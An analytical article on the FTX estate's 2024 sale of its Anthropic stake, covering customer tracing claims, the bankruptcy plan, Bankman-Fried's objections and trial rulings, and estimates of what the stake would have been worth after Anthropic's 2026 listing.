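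Andrew Dietderich, the estate's lawyer, replied that a sale would only turn the shares into cash. Customers who could prove they owned the shares could claim the cash instead. The debtors settled the objection by adding wording to the order that preserved customers' right to make that claim. Judge Dorsey could then approve the sale procedures without deciding who owned the shares.

Dietderich's reply was a good answer to anyone who feared the money would disappear, but a weaker one to anyone who wanted to keep the shares, because an owner can normally refuse to sell. Adler's clients had some leverage because of *In re Whitehall Jewelers Holdings* (2008), in which another Delaware bankruptcy judge would not let a jewellery chain sell consigned goods until the court had decided who owned them, since section 363 covers only the estate's property. But Whitehall's suppliers could point to particular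 pieces of jewellery, while FTX's customers would have had to trace their money through Alameda's accounts.

### What the money trail could prove

There was good evidence that customers' money had supported the purchase in a general sense. Clifton Bay's money had come mainly from Alameda, which could borrow customers' funds. At Bankman-Fried's trial, prosecutors treated Anthropic as one of the investments he had made with customers' money. Their accounting expert, Peter Easton of the University of Notre Dame, traced deposits through Alameda into investments, property and political donations. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) goes further, describing the whole $500 million as customer deposits.

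To win ownership of a particular asset, though, a claimant has to trace their money into it. If the money passed through a mixed account, the Third Circuit applies the "lowest intermediate balance" rule, as it did in *City of Farrell v. Sharon Steel* (1994). Suppose $100 of customers' money goes into an account that already holds $400 of Alameda's own. Alameda spends all but $30, then tops the account up to $500 from its trading profits and buys shares. Customers can trace at most $30 into those shares, because Alameda had already spent the rest of their money. Alameda also had trading income and loans from outside lenders, so applying this rule could have substantially reduced the customers' claim.

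Even successful tracing would have helped some customers at the expense of others. Alameda paid Anthropic in October 2021, so customers who first deposited money in 2022 could not have funded the payment. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924). It refused to put some of Charles Ponzi's victims ahead of the rest when they could not identify their own money in his accounts, and held that equal treatment was fairer.

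No court appears to have decided who owned the Anthropic shares or the proceeds. The debtors and the main customer groups settled the wider dispute over customer property in the reorganization plan, which Dorsey confirmed on 7 October 2024 and which took effect the following January. Customers gave up the argument that they owned the group's assets, and in return they received priority over other creditors when the estate distributed them. The estate had already sold the shares by then, so customers could have won only part of $1.34 billion in cash by pursuing the argument. The plan offered them the full dollar value of their claims with interest, so the settlement was probably a good deal for most of them.

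### Bankman-Fried's complaint

Bankman-Fried has long maintained that FTX had enough to repay everyone. He said so again at his sentencing on 28 March 2024, six days after Clifton Bay signed the first sale agreement. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that there had always been enough assets and that victims deserved "the actual assets at the value they are worth now". In a prison interview the next year, he called handing the company to Ray his "biggest mistake", according to Digital Money Box's *Sam Bankman-Fried Says Handing FTX to CEO John Ray Was ‘Biggest Mistake’*.

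He returned to the subject as Anthropic prepared to go public. In October 2026 he told *The Economist* that he had paid his debts, in an interview that Hindustan Times republished as *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* (2026). Grigera Naón reported that in November Bankman-Fried complained to *The New York Times* about the sale of the shares and criticized the administrators who had taken over FTX.

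The complaint has serious arguments behind it. By February 2024 the debtors expected to pay customers' dollar claims in full, so they were no longer selling to cover a shortfall. They also did not need to foresee the events of 2026 to do better. In March 2025, a year after the first sale, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion, about three and a half times the $17 billion implied by the estate's price.

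Basis Desk points to other early sales that look poor in hindsight. In 2023 the estate sold a $200,000 stake in Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for what it had cost. SpaceX later reportedly agreed to buy Anysphere at a $60 billion valuation. In 2024 the estate sold 25 million to 30 million locked Solana tokens at about $64 each, and the token's price reached $293.31 the following January.

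The Solana example is less damaging to the estate than it looks. On 20 November 2026, when Basis Desk published its article, Solana was trading at $68.50. If the estate had kept the tokens until Anthropic went public, it would have gained 7% in more than two years, which is less than the plan paid creditors in interest for one year. Some of FTX's investments had also lost money. FTX paid nearly $300 million for the derivatives exchange LedgerX in 2021, and Ray's team sold it for $50 million, according to Digital Money Box. A policy of holding investments would have meant keeping ones like these as well as Anthropic.

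Bankman-Fried's claim that FTX always had enough assets is also false if he means the coins customers thought they had. The debtors reported that when it filed for bankruptcy, FTX.com held only 0.1% of the bitcoin its customers believed was there. The estate could repay customers in full only because the law had fixed their claims at November 2022 prices.

### Why the jury did not hear what the stake was worth

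The Anthropic stake was already gaining value when Bankman-Fried went on trial in October 2023. Amazon had announced its own investment in Anthropic the month before. Prosecutors asked the judge, Lewis Kaplan of the federal court in Manhattan, to keep evidence of the stake's current value from the jury, and he agreed.

Someone who takes customers' money by deceit commits fraud when he takes it, even if he hopes to pay it back and even if what he later buys with it does well. Anthropic's value in 2023 was therefore weak evidence of whether Bankman-Fried had deceived customers in 2021 and 2022, and it might have led jurors to acquit him because the victims stood to recover their money. Kaplan made the same point at sentencing with the example of a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a lighter sentence because he can now repay it.

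Bankman-Fried lost his appeal in June 2026, as Digital Journal's *US appellate court upholds Sam Bankman-Fried criminal sentence* (2026) reported. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to consider whether prosecutors should have been allowed to present evidence of customers' losses, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). His objection has some merit, because jurors who hear that customers lost billions, but not that the money might come back, get an incomplete picture of the harm. But evidence that the money might come back would not have shown that customers had let Alameda use their deposits.

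Kaplan's ruling was about what bears on criminal guilt, so it doesn't support either side on whether Ray's team was right to sell the shares five months later.

### What the shares would be worth now

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Trading began on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day.

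Multiplying the estate's 44.5 million shares by $97.17 gives $4.3 billion. Basis Desk's figure of $43.3 billion is ten times that because Anthropic had split its stock. Each Class A and Class N share became ten on 17 September, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). The estate had owned preferred stock, which the split did not directly cover. But preferred stock normally converts into proportionally more common shares after a common-stock split, so the estate's holding would have converted into about 445 million common shares.

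The company's total share count supports this. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares, against about 568 million in January 2024. Without a split, Anthropic would have had to issue more than 30 new shares for every existing one. The split makes the January 2024 count equivalent to 5.7 billion, and an increase from there to 18 billion is plausible for a company that had raised a great deal of money in between.

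Several much larger estimates have circulated.

| Method | Value of the estate's former stake |
|---|---:|
| 445.4 million shares at the $83 offering price | $37.0 billion |
| 445.4 million shares at the $97.17 first close | $43.3 billion |
| 445.4 million shares at the $111.50 opening price | $49.7 billion |
| 7.84% of a company worth about $960 billion | $75 billion |
| 7.84% of a company worth $1.5 trillion | $117.6 billion |

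The last two figures are wrong because they apply the estate's percentage from January 2024 and ignore later dilution. At the offering, the same holding would have been about 2.5% of the 18 billion shares, worth roughly $37 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) says that its estimate does not account for later dilution, but its headline omits this caveat.

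Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports a lower valuation than Scripps News does, although the share price had risen. The two valuations imply different share counts, 13.4 billion and 18 billion, and the larger count probably includes options and similar rights. The 7.84% figure included them, so the fair comparison is 2.5%, which is based on the larger count. The smaller count would put the stake at 3.3%.

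Grigera Naón estimated Jane Street's stake at about $35 billion by counting all the shares the estate sold for $1.34 billion, including those sold to other buyers, and valuing them at the top of the price range Anthropic had proposed. Jane Street paid $100 million for its shares. If it kept them all, they were worth about $3.2 billion at the close of the first day of trading.

Even $43.3 billion is a value on paper. Anthropic (2026) planned to offer 825 million shares in total, of which existing stockholders were selling fewer than 24 million. The estate's 445 million shares would have equaled more than half of the entire offering. Large holders also usually agree not to sell for some months after a company goes public. An estate that had waited would probably still have held most of its shares in December 2026, leaving its creditors exposed to changes in the share price.

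### Who would have received the gain

Under the confirmed plan, most of the roughly $42 billion difference between $43.3 billion and $1.34 billion would have gone to people other than the customers.

Once customers have received their dollar claims and the 9% interest, they and some lenders can receive money from the supplemental fund. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator, agreed to put its own $4 billion claim behind theirs and pay what it recovers into the fund. Customer and other non-governmental claims came to $11.2 billion. Even if nobody had been paid until November 2026, four years of interest would have added about $4 billion and the fund another $4 billion, for a total of roughly $19 billion. The estate expected to raise about $14 billion to $15 billion without its Anthropic shares. Adding $43.3 billion for the shares would have left a surplus of nearly $40 billion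 before tax and costs.

Interest only compensates customers for waiting, so the most they could have missed under this plan is roughly the $4 billion in the fund, less whatever it eventually pays them. The $4 billion is a tenth of the headline figure.

A surplus would normally go to the owners, and Bankman-Fried owned about 67% of Clifton Bay. If the court had treated Clifton Bay as a separate company with no obligations except its $1.5 billion of debts to affiliates, his portion of a $43.3 billion holding would have been about $28 billion. He would have had little chance of keeping it, because the confirmed plan pools the main debtors' assets and gives him nothing for his shares, Kaplan ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion, and the other FTX companies could have sued to recover money he had taken. A surplus that large would also have given customers a strong reason to revive the claim that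 they owned the shares.

Judging when the shares should have been sold depends heavily on who owned them. If customers did, they were entitled to the whole gain, and Ray's team sold the shares without their consent. But if the owner was Clifton Bay, customers stood to lose if the price fell, while most of a very large gain would have gone to others. In that case, a manager whose first duty was to creditors had little reason to take that risk for them by holding the shares.

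### Whether the estate could have kept some of the shares

Waiting had drawbacks besides the risk that Anthropic would fail. Interest on $11.2 billion of claims is about $1 billion a year. Anthropic's stock had no public market, so the estate could not count on selling quickly if it needed cash. In March 2024 the estate's surplus was also less secure than it later became, because the IRS was still claiming about $24 billion.

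These are better reasons for selling most of the shares than for selling all of them. The last third brought in $452 million, about 4% of the $11.2 billion of claims. By around the time of that sale, the tax authority had agreed to take $200 million, plus $685 million that would rank behind customers' claims. The estate could have kept those 15 million shares and still expected enough cash to cover the face value of customers' claims, though with less left over for interest. At the first day's closing price, the shares would have been worth $14.6 billion.

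The estate could have kept the shares without delaying other payments. It began paying creditors in February 2025 and had distributed nearly $8 billion by late September that year. A trust could have held the remaining shares while the estate made those payments.

Giving shares directly to customers would have been much harder. US securities law generally requires a company to start filing public reports once 2,000 people, or 500 who do not meet tests of wealth or experience, hold a class of its shares. FTX faced millions of claims, so a direct distribution could have forced Anthropic into public reporting more than two years before it chose to list. Anthropic also had a say over who became a shareholder.

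A trust registered as a single Anthropic shareholder might have avoided that problem. Creditors who wanted the exposure could have taken units in the trust in place of some of their cash, and the other creditors could have been paid in full. Only those who chose the risk would have borne it, and ordinary customers could have held an investment that the 2024 sales reserved for institutions and wealthy buyers. The structure was conceivable, since Anthropic accepted several pooled vehicles as buyers in March 2024, but a trust for thousands of creditors in dozens of countries would have been a bigger request. Ray's team would have needed Anthropic's consent, an exemption from securities registration for the units, and a price at which to exchange them for claims. Customers, who had been locked out of their accounts since 2022, would have had to decide whether the units were worth waiting for.
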